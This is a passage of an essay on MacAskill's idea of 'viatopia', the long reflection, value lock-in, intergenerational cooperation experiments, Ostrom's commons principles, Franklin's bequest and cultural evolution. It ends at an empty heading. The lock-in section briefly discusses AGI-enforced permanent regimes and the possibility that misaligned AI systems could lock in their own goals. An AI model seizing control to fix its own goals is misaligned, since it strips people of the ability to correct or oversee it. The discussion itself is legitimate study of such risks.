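In Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026), MacAskill suggests aiming for an intermediate state that puts society on track for a near-best future, even if nobody yet knows what such a future would contain. He calls this state viatopia, meaning "by way of this place". Opponents of slavery could similarly agree on ending it without deciding what people would do with their freedom. Likewise, a teenager who doesn't know what to do with her life can still see that a good education will help.

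### What counts as being on track

In a footnote, MacAskill defines a viatopia more exactly as a society whose expected value is at least half that of a guaranteed best feasible outcome. As before, "best feasible" means the 99.99th percentile. The expected value is based on the probabilities that a highly intelligent and well-informed observer would assign.

If the best feasible outcome is worth 1 and extinction is worth 0, a society with a 60% chance of the best outcome and a 40% chance of extinction has an expected value of 0.6. It is therefore a viatopia, despite the high risk of extinction. If the chance of extinction is instead 25%, with a 15% chance of a future as bad as the best one is good, the expected value falls to 0.45 and the society no longer qualifies. A society certain to get 60% of the best value does qualify, although it will never reach a near-best future, which requires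 90%. MacAskill estimates that, if humanity survives, the future is worth 5% to 10% of what it might be, so a viatopia would have prospects at least five to ten times better than ours.

He adjusts the definition for people with other moral views. An outcome includes a society's whole history, so someone who objects to a kindly dictator's seizure of power can deny that any outcome the dictator brings about is near-best. For people who think value can't be measured in units, he defines a viatopia as a state with a very high chance of a near-best outcome and a very low chance of an astronomically bad one, which rules out the society with a 40% chance of extinction.

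Nobody can calculate these probabilities, so MacAskill looks for things that would help a society whatever its goals. Rawls called health, freedom of thought and wealth "primary goods", because a rational person wants them whatever else she wants. MacAskill's equivalents for a whole society are material abundance, scientific and technological ability, a very low risk of catastrophe, and the ability to gain from trade and to avoid war and other wasteful competition.

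A tyrant would want most of these too, so MacAskill adds conditions that help people steer the future. People should keep a wide range of futures possible, and be able and willing to reflect on their values. Better arguments should win public debates in the long run, and collective decisions should give people as much as possible of what they value. These arrangements should also be hard to overturn. He calls the list provisional. A commenter, David Mathers, pointed out that it didn't address concentrated wealth and power. Two weeks later, MacAskill and Guive Assadi addressed power in Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), recommending that no single country or company dominate the institutions that govern AGI.

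Mathers also asked why people who are so bad at describing utopia should be any better at describing viatopia. If they aren't, changing the goal gains nothing. The best reply is that it is easier to know what will be useful than what is best. Many reformers of 1900 imagined perfect societies that most of us would hate to live in, but they also wanted literacy, peace and cures for infectious diseases, and hardly anyone now thinks they were wrong about those. This reply doesn't work for the formal definition, though, because nobody can say whether a society has half the best feasible value in prospect without some idea of what the best futures contain. The reply also gives no way to decide how much wealth to sacrifice for a lower risk of catastrophe.

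MacAskill promised later essays on what a viatopia would be like. Forethought's *William MacAskill*, a list of his articles up to April 2026, has no second essay under the name "viatopia", but it includes related work on world government and on a global convention to manage the arrival of superintelligence.

### How the advice differs from piecemeal reform

Simon, the commenter who defended markets, pointed out that piecemeal reformers also want abundance and a low risk of catastrophe, and asked for cases where they and MacAskill would act differently.

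MacAskill's main example is the speed of AI development. People could hurry, to cure diseases and end poverty sooner, or slow down and use the time to become wiser, safer and better at cooperating. Disease and recklessness are both urgent problems, so the rule "solve the most urgent problem first" doesn't decide between the two options. The rule may also favour speed, since everyone can see the people who are dying now. Someone aiming at viatopia would ask which choice leaves society better able to steer its future.

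*Beyond Existential Risk* contains a clearer answer to Simon. The vague law on claiming distant star systems harms no one today, so a piecemeal reformer can leave it for later. MacAskill and Assadi want governments to ban such claims temporarily, because whoever reaches a star system first may be able to keep it forever. They also want major treaties on space and on the rights of digital minds to lapse unless governments renew them.

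They describe another case in which removing the most urgent danger would be a mistake. Small groups of terrorists have gained weapons that could kill everyone, and governments can reduce the risk of extinction from 1% to zero by forming a strong world government. But that government would permanently tighten control over its citizens and reduce cultural and moral diversity, making the future 5% less valuable. If an unharmed future is worth 1, refusing the government gives an expected value of 0.99, and accepting it gives 0.95. Accepting it would be better only if the risk of extinction were above 5%.

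A far-sighted piecemeal reformer could accept all this by counting an approaching irreversible decision as an urgent problem. The disagreement is then mostly about what to call urgent, and is smaller than MacAskill suggests. He also warned in Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025) that he had not examined the practical actions he suggested in depth.

Another commenter, Tristan Katz, thought it was wrong to offer a positive vision of such a dangerous transition without saying people should delay it. But delay is compatible with aiming at viatopia. MacAskill and Assadi suggest international agreements on AI, including limits on computing power, as one way to give people more time to deliberate.

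### Ten thousand years of thinking, or a few months

MacAskill and Ord had earlier proposed the long reflection, a period in which humanity is safe from calamity and people work out what the most flourishing society would be. It is one possible kind of viatopia, in which people put off choices they cannot undo until they better understand what is at stake.

For anyone who cares mainly about the distant future, waiting loses very little. Ord estimated that about one part in five billion of the galaxies we could ever reach moves out of reach each year, so ten thousand years of discussion would lose about one part in 500,000. But if the delay also holds up medicine, it matters much more to somebody who dies because that medicine came too late.

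In 2018 MacAskill imagined ten billion people debating for 10,000 years. By 2026 he thought superintelligent AI might do so much of the thinking that the debate could be short. Stefan Torges disagrees in *How long is the long reflection?* (2026), an essay for Forethought. He accepts that AI could supply facts, proofs and new arguments very quickly, but he thinks people change what they care about by living through experiences, which nobody else can do for them.

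Torges imagines that an AI simulates his future reflection and reports that he would come to value a particular crystalline structure above everything else. He doesn't value it now, and hearing the report wouldn't change that. He could hand his decisions to an AI that acts for this wiser self, but he would be giving the future to someone whose aims he neither shares nor understands. Torges concludes that people will have to choose how long to reflect. They could finish within months if they let AI decide nearly everything, but might need thousands of years if they insist on reflecting for themselves. He allows an exception if there are moral facts so compelling that anyone who grasped them would want to act on them.

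Wei Dai, another commenter, doubts that time alone would help. People disagree strongly about which arguments are good, and he thinks the vast majority lack the ability and philosophical training to reflect well on their values. People also use moral views to compete for status, and few will admit this because doing so lowers their status. He expects AI to make these problems worse, or at least not to solve them. He thinks we need a breakthrough in metaphilosophy, the study of how to do philosophy, that is convincing enough for everyone to accept.

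MacAskill (2025) suggests in *Bootstrapping to viatopia* that short periods of reflection could lead to longer ones. People who can't agree on how to settle a moral question may still agree to postpone a decision for five years, and could spend part of that time arranging a better way to decide. They can also agree fairly widely on what ruins a debate, such as jailing critics or bribing judges.

This would give them tolerable conditions for thinking, but not the agreement Dai is looking for. Two groups could reason under those conditions for a thousand years and still want incompatible things. They would then have to trade or divide the galaxies between them. Dai's objection is therefore a stronger argument against expecting everyone to converge than against hoping for a good bargain.

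### Whether people leave bad societies for better ones

The philosopher Robert Nozick proposed a way to do without agreement. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), he argued that no single society could be best for everybody, and described a framework in which people set up whatever communities they like. A community may be communist, devout or very strict, but it may not force its way of life on outsiders, and its members must be free to leave. People try many communities, abandon the ones they dislike and copy the ones that work. A central authority settles conflicts between communities and protects the right to leave.

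The "morally exploratory world" in MacAskill's *What We Owe the Future* (2022) has much the same structure as Nozick's framework. Nozick valued the framework largely because it lets people live as they choose. MacAskill hopes that free choice will also make the best societies win over time, with migration showing which ones people prefer. Simon suggested a similar evolutionary process, in which there are many kinds of civilisation and some arrangement makes those with the happiest people grow fastest.

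Some evidence suggests that free exit puts pressure on bad governments. Between 1949 and 1961, more than 2.5 million people left East Germany for the West, many of them young and skilled. East Germany's rulers responded by building the Berlin Wall. When people found a way out through Hungary in 1989, their departure helped bring down the government within months. In both periods, exit worked only while another country kept a route open.

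The economist Albert Hirschman pointed out in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) that leaving a bad organisation can also let it carry on. Nigeria's railways kept performing badly despite competition from lorries, and he thought one reason was that the customers most likely to complain had switched to lorries.

Even when all migrants choose the better society, it may not become the larger one. Suppose a strict society and a liberal one start with a million people each. The strict society's population doubles every generation, but a fifth of its young people then leave for the liberal society, and no one moves the other way. The liberal society has fewer children, so without migrants it would shrink by a fifth each generation. After five generations, the strict society has 10.5 million people and the liberal one has 5.4 million. If these rates continue, the strict society will keep about two-thirds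 of the total population.

People also choose a society for what it does for them. If one town spends $2,000 per household each year on treating its farm animals well and its neighbour spends nothing, families who don't care about animals will move to the neighbour. The animals can't move, and neither can digital workers if their owner controls the computers they run on. A town that taxes its rich to support its poor may likewise lose the rich and attract more of the poor.

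Finally, people who leave do not take the land with them. A government whose machines do all the work might lose little when its citizens leave. Free exit can protect people from very bad treatment if they know about the alternatives and can afford to move. But it gives little reason to expect that the best societies will end up with most of the people or most of the resources.

### How values could become permanent

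All these proposals depend on people still being able to change course. In *AGI and Lock-In* (2022), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman defined lock-in as a large and lasting drop in uncertainty about how some feature of the world will turn out in the long run. A locked-in society can still change in other ways. For example, one that is certain never to free its slaves might change its government every few years.

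Rulers have often tried to make their values permanent. In 1209 Pope Innocent III launched a crusade against the Cathars, a Christian sect in southern France. It killed about 200,000 people, and by 1350 the sect had vanished from Europe, according to Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025). But no medieval pope could determine what Catholics would believe in 2000. In that essay, MacAskill explains that rulers have died, their successors have had their own ideas, and institutions have not reliably carried out a dead founder's wishes. Rebellions, inventions, natural disasters and foreign armies have also disrupted their plans.

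Finnveden and his co-authors argue that AGI could remove most of these obstacles. As MacAskill retells the argument, a dominant government would first train an AI to understand a constitution and to aim to enforce it. It would then give the AI command of all military and police robots and the power to stop anyone from building robots with other loyalties. It would store copies of the AI in many places. As the working systems learned and changed, the government would run the original AI to check that they still had the same goal. MacAskill compares this to consulting the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton about the American constitution instead of asking the Supreme Court.

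Keeping the copies safe may be the easiest part. If each of ten sites has a 1% chance of being destroyed in any year, and the surviving sites replace lost copies before the next year begins, the chance of losing all ten in the same year is 0.01^10, or one in a hundred billion billion. This assumes that no single war or computer virus could reach every site. It is harder to be sure that an AI would apply an old text sensibly to circumstances its writers never imagined, even with the original version on hand.

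MacAskill describes several other routes. A dictator could live indefinitely, or staff his army and police with digital copies of himself. People could alter their own minds; for example, a zealot could make himself unable to doubt his religion. Parents and companies could choose the values of the children and machines they create, and so make the moral views of their time permanent without any dictator. A regime that designed its citizens could leave its borders open, because nobody would want to leave. Ord calls a world like this a "desired dystopia", as *What is lock-in?* explains. Its people are misguided in wanting it, and it falls far short of what they could have achieved.

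A ruler wouldn't need all this technology at the start, either. MacAskill imagines leaders who can secure their power for ten years, use that time to secure it for another 20, and use those 20 to secure it for another 40. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity". Whether it works depends on how fast their risk of losing power falls. If the risk stays at 10% per period, they have only a 35% chance of surviving ten of these doubling periods, or about 10,000 years. If it starts at 10% and halves each period, they have an 81% chance of ruling for ever.

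MacAskill expects events this century to remove about a third of the variance in how good the future could be, mostly in ways other than extinction or AI taking control. This is a judgement about technologies that don't yet exist. Critics often reply that the effects of our actions will fade, as those of most past events seem to have done. MacAskill answers that a roulette ball is also unpredictable until it settles in a slot. The analogy shows that constant change can end, but not that it will end soon.

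Karnofsky made a similar case for lock-in. In Cold Takes' *Weak point in “most important century”*, he then called his discussion rather hand-wavy and noted that it lacked an in-depth technical report. *AGI and Lock-In* later supplied much of the missing detail. Its main scenario still requires people to build AI systems that reliably keep the goals they are given. If they fail, a ruler can't use AI to preserve his values, though the AI systems might lock in their own goals.

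In a discussion of *Against Maxipok*, a commenter objected that most lock-ins that moved us away from the best futures would probably destroy more than 90% of the future's value and so already count as existential catastrophes. If so, people who work to prevent such catastrophes wouldn't need a separate goal. MacAskill and Assadi reply that several groups may divide the galaxies between them. If the group that would use them best gets 30% of them instead of 20%, and the others create nothing of value, the future is 50% better, even though nobody has prevented an existential catastrophe.

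### Staying open for long enough

A viatopia must be stable enough that nobody can seize control of it, but people must also be able to correct its mistakes. To stop anyone from locking in everything, people may have to lock in a few things, such as free speech and the right to leave. MacAskill called this the lock-in paradox in *What We Owe the Future*.

The longer people want to reflect, the more stable an open society must be. If there is a 1% chance each year that somebody seizes permanent control, the society has a 37% chance of lasting a century and almost no chance of lasting a thousand years. To have a 90% chance of lasting through 10,000 years of reflection, it must keep the yearly risk below about one in 95,000. People who insist on doing all their own reflecting therefore need a far safer world than people who let AI do most of it.

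In *"Long Reflection" Is Crazy Bad Idea* (2021), Hanson argued that achieving such stability would itself be dangerous. Many small choices add up within a few decades to changes that nobody can practically reverse. A world government would have to interfere far more deeply to prevent such changes for centuries than to prevent nuclear war or a pandemic. People would grow used to a static world in which everyone discusses values, and many would come to think it ideal. If ending the reflection required a strong consensus, a small group could prolong it, perhaps forever.

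This is a serious objection to halting all irreversible change, but Hanson accepts that people might slow down a few kinds of change for a limited time. The proposed ban on space claims is a slowdown of this kind. It would postpone only one decision and let people marry, trade, invent and argue as they do now.

Even a narrow ban could lapse. If governments must renew it every 20 years and have a 90% chance of agreeing each time, it has a 59% chance of surviving five renewals. If it lapsed even once, someone could claim star systems and perhaps hold them for ever. A ban with no expiry date would avoid this risk, but it might leave later generations stuck with a rule that had become harmful.

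A reader of Forethought's newsletter suggested that people should never settle on a final answer and aim instead for a viatopia "all the way down". This would suit those who value freedom and inquiry for their own sake. Others would want some way to end the discussion, because the galaxies would go unused while it continued. If ending it requires 90% of people to agree, any group of 11% can prolong it indefinitely, but if a bare majority is enough, 51% can settle the galaxies in a way that the other 49% can never undo.

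## Institutions that protect what later people will need

A society that hopes to keep its choices open for centuries needs each generation to leave something for the next, but later people can't pay for it or punish anyone who takes too much. Researchers have tested some rules for this in experiments, and villages, charities and parliaments have tried others, some for hundreds of years.

### A pool that refills for the next group

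In *Cooperating with the future* (2014), Hauser, Rand and colleagues introduced the intergenerational goods game. Five people share a pool of 100 units, which they can exchange for money, and each may take up to 20. If they take 50 or fewer in total, the pool refills for a new group of five. If they take more, it does not refill, and every later group gets nothing. After each group, there is an 80% chance that another will follow. Players gain nothing by leaving units for the next group, so a purely selfish player would take 20.

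The researchers started 20 pools in which all the players chose freely. Most players were restrained, and 68% took 10 units or fewer. Even so, only four of the 18 pools that went on to a second group were full when it arrived. Two lasted until the third group and none until the fourth.

In another 20 pools, each player proposed an amount, and everyone in the group received the median, or middle, proposal. All 20 pools lasted until the game ended.

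If cooperators always ask for 10 units and everyone else asks for 20, a simple calculation shows why voting helped so much. With free choice, one player asking for 20 is enough to empty the pool in a group of five. If 68% of people are cooperators, only about 15% of groups will consist entirely of cooperators. Under the median rule, three cooperators are enough to preserve the pool, and about 81% of groups will have at least three. Voting also raised the share of cooperators to 88%, probably because people no longer had to fear that others would take more while they held back. At that share, nearly 99% of groups would have at least three cooperators.

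Balmford, Marino and Hauser (2023) separated these two effects in *Voting Sustains Intergenerational Cooperation, Even When the Tipping Point Threshold is Ambiguous*. In their version, a group could safely take only 40 units. With free choice, 17% of pools refilled, compared with 88% with voting. They then used the players' decisions to simulate many groups, and 19% of simulated pools refilled with free choice. Applying the median rule to the same decisions raised this to 33%, while the decisions of people who knew they were voting raised it to 90%. Most of the improvement therefore came from people asking for less when they voted.

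The exact limits of real fisheries and climates aren't known, so the researchers also told some players only that the limit lay between 30 and 50. Under voting, 85% of pools still refilled, compared with 23% under free choice.

Voting worked much less well when some players could ignore the result. Hauser and his co-authors tried a version in which the vote bound three players and the other two could take what they liked. In simulations based on the players' choices, only 1.5% of pools survived 15 groups, compared with 84% when the vote bound everyone. The researchers liken this version to the Kyoto Protocol, a climate treaty that bound only some countries.

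The median rule also works only if most players are willing to hold back. If three of the five want to take everything, they will win the vote. The players risked very little money. American voters have rewarded disaster relief but not prevention, and they may be less generous when they have more to lose. Balmford and colleagues note that voting can even backfire when people elect representatives to decide for them. Hauser and colleagues compared 128 countries and found that more democratic ones had more sustainable energy policies, after allowing for income and several other differences, but such a comparison can't establish that democracy was the cause.

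### A negotiator for people not yet born

The economist Tatsuyoshi Saijo wanted a method that depended less on existing goodwill, so he proposed that some living people negotiate on behalf of later generations. In *Future Design*, Saijo (2019) recalls that a colleague then told him about the Iroquois, who were said to consider important decisions from the standpoint of the seventh generation to come. Future Design became the name of his approach, and the Japanese township of Yahaba was the first to use it.

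*Negotiating with the future* (Kamijo, Komiya and colleagues, 2016) tested the idea with students in Japan. Groups of three had ten minutes to choose between 3,600 yen and 2,700 yen and agree how to divide the money. If a group took the larger sum, both amounts fell by 900 yen for the next group. In some groups, one member was told to negotiate on behalf of later groups, though that member was still paid from the present group's money.

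Of the 35 groups with a negotiator, 21 chose the smaller, sustainable sum, compared with 7 of the 25 groups without one. The negotiators also seem to have persuaded others. In their groups, 54% of the ordinary members ended up favouring the sustainable choice, against 28% of people in groups without a negotiator.

The evidence is weaker than those figures suggest. The 60 decisions came from only 12 chains, and they were not independent because each group could see what earlier groups in its chain had chosen. The researchers also suspect that Japanese students may have felt pressure to do what their professors seemed to want. A negotiator made restraint more common, but only one of the seven chains with negotiators made the sustainable choice every time. If one unsustainable choice were enough to destroy the resource, the other six chains would have lost it.

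Shahrier, Kotani and Saijo (2016), in *Intergenerational sustainability and the degree of capitalism in the society*, repeated the experiment with 504 adults in Bangladesh. In Dhaka, the capital, 13 of 42 groups with a negotiator chose the sustainable option, as did 12 of 42 without one. In farming villages, 36 of 42 groups with a negotiator chose it, as did 31 of 42 without one. The difference in the villages could easily be due to chance, and the effect across both places was not statistically significant. Where people lived mattered far more than whether they had a negotiator. The researchers attribute the gap between Dhaka and the villages to competitive city life, but admit they can't say which of the many differences between the two places was responsible.

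A newer survey from Taiwan is more encouraging. *The impact of imaginary future generations on the preference for carbon tax schemes* (Kuo, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that asking a random half of respondents to imagine themselves as members of a future generation raised the probability of their choosing a carbon tax over a scheme without one by 11%. But nobody had to pay the tax they chose, and the paper cites another study in which a similar exercise did not make people more willing to donate to environmental groups.

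### Five centuries of grazing at Törbel

People who leave units in the goods game get nothing back, but villagers who spare the grass this summer can expect to use it next summer. This makes a shared pasture easier to protect. Chang, Kristensen and colleagues (2021), in *Having a stake in the future and perceived population density influence intergenerational cooperation*, found that players left more for the next group if they had a 50% chance of receiving the pool again themselves. (Oddly, the effect disappeared when they also heard a recording of people chatting.)

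Törbel is a village of about 600 people in the Swiss Alps. Its families own their gardens and grain plots privately but share the high summer pastures and the forests. In *Governing the Commons*, the political scientist Elinor Ostrom (1990) used the anthropologist Robert Netting's research to explain how this arrangement had lasted. In 1483 the residents formed an association to regulate the shared land. An outsider who bought a field gained no right to the pasture. A 1517 regulation barred anyone from sending more cows up the mountain than he could feed through the winter.

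A family with enough hay for four cows can send four to the summer pasture, but it can't buy 20 in spring, fatten them on the common grass and sell them in autumn. The rule is also easy to enforce. All the cows go up together, and the herdsmen have to count them anyway, because each family's share of the summer's cheese depends on how many it sent. The official who punished families for sending too many kept half of each fine, so he had good reason to check.

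The villagers also had a practical way to divide firewood and timber. A forester marked the trees that were ready, teams of households cut them and stacked the logs in roughly equal piles, and the households then drew lots for the piles. Because the people stacking the wood didn't know which pile they would get, they gained nothing by making one bigger.

Families wanted hay, cheese and timber within a year or two. These rules let them get these things without ruining the land for their descendants, and did not require anyone to care about people living centuries later. The villagers knew about private property, but Netting argued that they kept common ownership for land that produced little per hectare, had unreliable yields, and needed many people to maintain it.

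The system had drawbacks too. Törbel kept outsiders off its pasture, and before the nineteenth century, late marriage, celibacy and emigration limited how many people lived off the land. Ostrom claimed only that its rules had worked for a long time in a harsh place, not that they were the best possible. Later research by Haller and others describes other Swiss cases, in which corporations of commoners have managed pastures and forests for several centuries.

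### Ostrom's eight principles

Ostrom compared Törbel with other long-lived systems, including mountain villages in Japan and irrigation canals in Spain. Their rules differed widely, but she found eight principles behind them.

| Principle | What it helps to prevent |
|---|---|
| Clear boundaries around the resource and its users | Newcomers taking what members have saved |
| Rules that suit local conditions and share costs fairly | Limits that don't fit the land, and members who take much but contribute little |
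| A say for users in changing the rules | Outdated rules that nobody respects |
| Monitoring by users or people answerable to them | Secret overuse, and the suspicion that everyone else is cheating |
| Penalties that start small and increase | Driving people out over one mistake, or letting repeat offenders continue |
| Quick, cheap ways to settle disputes | Long feuds over what a rule means |
| Government respect for users' right to organise | Officials overruling local agreements |
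| Several levels of organisation for large systems | One village or canal damaging another |

In the Japanese village of Hirano, guards patrolled the commons and could demand cash and sake from people they caught breaking the rules. One guard found thirty people, including heads of leading households, cutting poles before the official date. They thought the headman had set the date too late and that they would lose their vegetables if they waited. As punishment, they had to make a donation to the village school. A harsher penalty might have led people who disagreed about the date to revolt against the rules.

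For centuries, farmers near Valencia have taken water disputes to a court that meets on Thursdays outside the cathedral. It uses no lawyers and decides at once. During a drought, a farmer could lose his crop while waiting for an ordinary court.

Ostrom had looked for principles in systems she already knew had survived, though she also examined failures. Later researchers tested her list on more cases. In 2010 Michael Cox, Gwen Arnold and Sergio Villamayor Tomás reviewed 91 studies and found good support for the principles, but recommended splitting three into more precise parts. Jacopo Baggio and colleagues compared 69 cases in 2016 and found that the importance of particular principles depended on whether people were managing forests, fisheries or irrigation.

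Such comparisons can't easily separate cause from effect, because villagers who already trust one another may find it easier both to monitor a forest and to preserve it. Tara Slough and colleagues dealt with this problem in 2021 by running randomised trials in six countries. They introduced monitoring in 400 communities and compared them with 347 others. After about a year, monitoring had modestly reduced the use of shared resources. The trials support one of the eight principles over a short period, but testing it this way over 500 years isn't possible.

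The principles are also hardest to apply where later people most need protection. A village can count its cows and keep strangers off its pasture, but no country can stop others from using the atmosphere.

### Franklin's two hundred years of interest

In 1789 Benjamin Franklin added a clause to his will leaving £1,000 each to Boston and Philadelphia. The cities were to lend the money at 5% interest to young married tradesmen who had completed an apprenticeship. Each borrower needed two respectable people to guarantee the loan and had to repay a tenth of it every year. After 100 years, each city was to spend about three-quarters of its fund on public works and lend out the rest for another century. Then the cities and their states would divide what remained.

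Franklin calculated that £1,000 would grow to £131,000 in the first century. If £31,000 of this remained invested, it would grow to £4,061,000 in the second. The table converts his forecasts at the exchange rate of his time, about $4.44 to the pound.

| | Franklin's forecast for each city | Boston | Philadelphia |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | $4,400 | $4,400 | $4,400 |
| After 100 years | $580,000 | about $390,000 | about $90,000 |
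| After 200 years | $18 million | about $5 million | just over $2 million |

Over the first century, Boston's fund grew by about 4.6% a year and Philadelphia's by about 3.1%, which left Boston with more than four times as much money. Factories were replacing the small workshops where apprentices had trained, so fewer people qualified for loans. Some borrowers didn't repay, and Philadelphia's managers were slow to pursue them. Boston's managers preserved more of the money by departing from Franklin's plan and putting most of their fund into an insurance company.

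The funds still did some good. Boston used its first payout, with a matching gift from Andrew Carnegie, to found a technical school, and Philadelphia gave its share to the Franklin Institute, which promotes science. Prices rose roughly fifteenfold over the 200 years, so Boston's final $5 million could buy about 75 times as much as the original gift.

But Franklin's example is discouraging for anyone who hopes to dominate the future by saving. Economic historians estimate that the dollar value of American output grew about 30,000-fold between 1790 and 1990, or by 5.3% a year. Even if Franklin's managers had earned 5% throughout and spent nothing, the fund would have grown only about 17,000-fold, and its share of the economy would have shrunk by nearly half. Hanson's argument that patient savers can gain influence requires returns above economic growth, and Franklin set his interest rate too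 low for that.

### What happens to a founder's wishes

A fund that earns excellent returns may still end up serving aims other than its founder's. This value drift can begin with the first staff the founder hires and continue because they help choose their successors. If trustees are replaced every 20 years, and each new group keeps nine-tenths of the priorities it inherits, about 35% of the founder's priorities will remain after 200 years.

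Henry Ford II complained of a similar drift when he resigned from the board of the Ford Foundation in 1976. His family's car company had paid for the foundation, but he thought its staff barely appreciated the capitalism that made their work possible. Others might consider the staff's aims better than his. Drift is bad for later people only if the new aims are worse than the old ones, and a founder is not an impartial judge of that.

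Courts and parliaments have also deliberately limited how long the dead can control property. Under the traditional English rule against perpetuities, a private gift had to take effect, if at all, within 21 years of the death of somebody alive when it was made. In 1797 Peter Thellusson, a London merchant, left most of his fortune to accumulate until all his living sons and grandsons had died. Parliament feared that such fortunes would become enormous, so it restricted similar wills in 1800. Thellusson's fortune did not become enormous, because management costs and lawsuits consumed most of the gains.

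Charities can last indefinitely, which is why Franklin could plan for two centuries. But if a charity's purpose becomes impossible or impractical, a court can approve a similar one. Lawyers call this *cy-près*, from the old French for "as near as possible".

Judges don't use this power just because they can think of a better use for the money. Beryl Buck, who died in 1975, left oil shares to help people in Marin County, a rich area near San Francisco. The shares soon became worth many times more than anyone had expected, and the foundation managing the gift asked to spend some of the money in poorer counties nearby. In 1986 a court refused because the money could still be spent in Marin. If Buck had given the foundation more discretion, it could have helped poorer people without asking a judge, but it could also have spent the money on things she disliked.

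### Offices for future generations

Some parliaments have tried to protect later people by law. The Well-being of Future Generations (Wales) Act of 2015 requires public bodies to pursue seven goals, including a healthier and more equal Wales, and to consider the long-term effects of their decisions. An independent commissioner advises them and can review their work, but can't overrule them.

In 2019 the Welsh government cancelled a motorway around Newport that the commissioner had opposed. Supporters of the Act often cite this decision, but the First Minister, Mark Drakeford, might have reached it without the Act. He said the road cost too much and that he would have rejected it on environmental grounds even if the money had been available. The same year, a judge refused to let campaigners use the Act to challenge a school's closure, because the Act's duties were too general for a court to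 enforce in that way.

Official reviews of Wales's Well-being of Future Generations Act are mixed. In 2020 the Auditor General for Wales found that public bodies were applying the Act but needed to do so more consistently. A committee of the Welsh parliament reported in 2021 that short-term funding made long-term planning difficult. In 2025 the Auditor General concluded that the Act had influenced how public bodies worked but was not driving the intended system-wide change. These reviews examined plans and decisions but did not compare Wales with a similar country without such a law, so we can't use them to estimate how much better off later people will be.

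Other offices have been abolished or weakened. Israel's parliament created a Commission for Future Generations in 2001 and let its commissioner comment on bills and ask for time to study them. Some members came to resent the interference. When the first commissioner's term ended in 2006, parliament did not appoint another, and it abolished the post in 2010. Hungary appointed an independent commissioner in 2008, then made the post a deputy position within the general ombudsman's office in 2012, with fewer powers and a smaller staff.

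In Hungary, a constitutional duty proved more durable than the independent office. The constitution that took effect in 2012 requires the state to preserve natural resources for future generations. In 2018 the Constitutional Court relied on this duty when it struck down a bill that would have let people drill wells up to 80 metres deep without a permit. This is a clearer effect than anything in the Welsh audits, because the bill would otherwise have become law. But a parliamentary majority large enough to amend the constitution could remove the duty.

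In September 2024, United Nations member states adopted a Declaration on Future Generations. They promised to take later people's interests into account, but the declaration is not legally binding, and they don't plan to review its implementation at a high-level meeting until 2028. Until then, the declaration mostly shows what governments say they intend.

International promises may also be harder to keep than national ones. *Ingroup favoritism and outgroup derogation in intergenerational cooperation* (2025) reports two experiments, one about Japan and China, with more than 3,000 people in total. People made more sustainable choices when future members of their own group would benefit, and more selfish ones when outsiders would. Törbel's villagers were saving grass for their own descendants, whereas a government that cuts its emissions helps everyone's descendants.

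The United Nations University has suggested that delegates at international meetings could act as "imaginary future persons", as in Saijo's experiments. This would be easy to try, but the results from Dhaka are a good reason to test it before relying on it.

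## How culture creates, keeps and loses what people value

A skill such as net-making disappears if a whole generation neglects it, whereas a pasture recovers if villagers leave it ungrazed for a few summers. Values can be lost in the same way as skills, because each generation has to learn them from the one before and may learn something else instead. This is one reason families and foundations have so rarely controlled the distant future.

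### Copying with mistakes

Hardly anyone could invent a good bow and arrow alone. A young hunter who copies an older hunter's bow usually makes a slightly worse one but now and then, by luck or experiment, makes a better one. If the next learners copy the better bow, the improvement lasts. After many generations, people can have tools that none of them could have designed, although nobody planned beyond the next hunt. Anthropologists call this cumulative culture.

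The anthropologist Joseph Henrich (2004), in *Demography and Cultural Evolution*, worked out when the improvements outweigh the mistakes. In his model, N people practise a skill, and every learner tries to copy the best of them. A typical copy is worse than the original by an amount α. Copies also differ from one another, and β measures how much. The average skill then changes in each generation by

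Δz = −α + β(0.577 + ln N)

Here Δz is the change in average skill, ln N is the natural logarithm of N, and 0.577 is a constant that comes from the curve Henrich assumed for the spread of copies. The first term is the typical loss in copying. The second is a gain, because the best of many practitioners is usually further above the average than the best of a few. Learners who copy the best practitioner can lose some of her skill and still end up better than the previous generation's average. Varied mistakes also help, since a few turn out to be improvements.

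The skill improves only if N is greater than e^(α/β − 0.577). Suppose α is eight times β for making nets and five times β for making clubs. Net-making then needs about 1,670 people to keep improving, and club-making needs about 83. With 4,000 people, both skills improve. If the number falls to 800, club-making keeps improving but net-making gets worse.

The benefit grows with the logarithm of the population size, N, so each doubling adds the same amount. Going from 1,000 learners to 2,000 helps as much as going from one million to two million.

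### Whether Tasmanians lost their tools

Rising seas cut Tasmania off from mainland Australia between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago. When Europeans arrived, Aboriginal Tasmanians had about two dozen kinds of tool, while people across the strait had nearly all of these and hundreds more. Henrich argued that isolation had left too few learners to sustain the hardest skills. He reckoned that if Tasmania had 4,000 inhabitants, about 800 would have been learning any craft practised by one sex.

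At the Rocky Cape site, archaeologists found one bone tool for every three stone tools from 7,000 years ago, but only one for every 15 from 4,000 years ago. Bone tools then disappeared. Stone tools became somewhat finer over the same period, as one would expect if they were easier to copy than bone tools.

Some archaeologists think the Tasmanians had little use for the missing tools on their cold coast. Henrich responded by pointing to the peoples of Tierra del Fuego, who lived in an even colder place and ate similar food, yet used bows, nets and barbed spears. These peoples had kept in touch with larger groups to the north.

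Vaesen, Collard and colleagues (2016), in *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity*, reject this account of Tasmania. They say that bone points are the only artefacts the Tasmanians are known to have given up, and that these were easy to make by breaking a long bone and rubbing the end on something rough. The Tasmanians went on making woven baskets and seaworthy bark canoes, which are harder. Vaesen and colleagues also found eight studies that compared population size with other possible influences on the complexity of tools and culture, such as environmental risk. Six found no effect of population size.

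Henrich, Boyd and colleagues replied in *Understanding cumulative cultural evolution* that most of these studies had measured the wrong population. A small band that often meets its neighbours may be learning from thousands of people, so the band's size is a poor measure of how many people it learns from. This is a fair point, but it makes the theory harder to test, because nobody knows how many people were sharing information 8,000 years ago.

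Henrich and colleagues had a better answer to the objection that hunter-gatherers learn mostly from their parents. If only a fraction p of learners copy the best practitioner and the rest copy their parents, p multiplies the whole right-hand side of Henrich's equation. Skills then change more slowly, but the number of people needed to sustain them stays the same. Henrich and colleagues left Tasmania for a separate paper and said that little depended on it. That seems wise, since the baskets and canoes make Tasmania a poor main example.

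### Nets, arrowheads and paper planes

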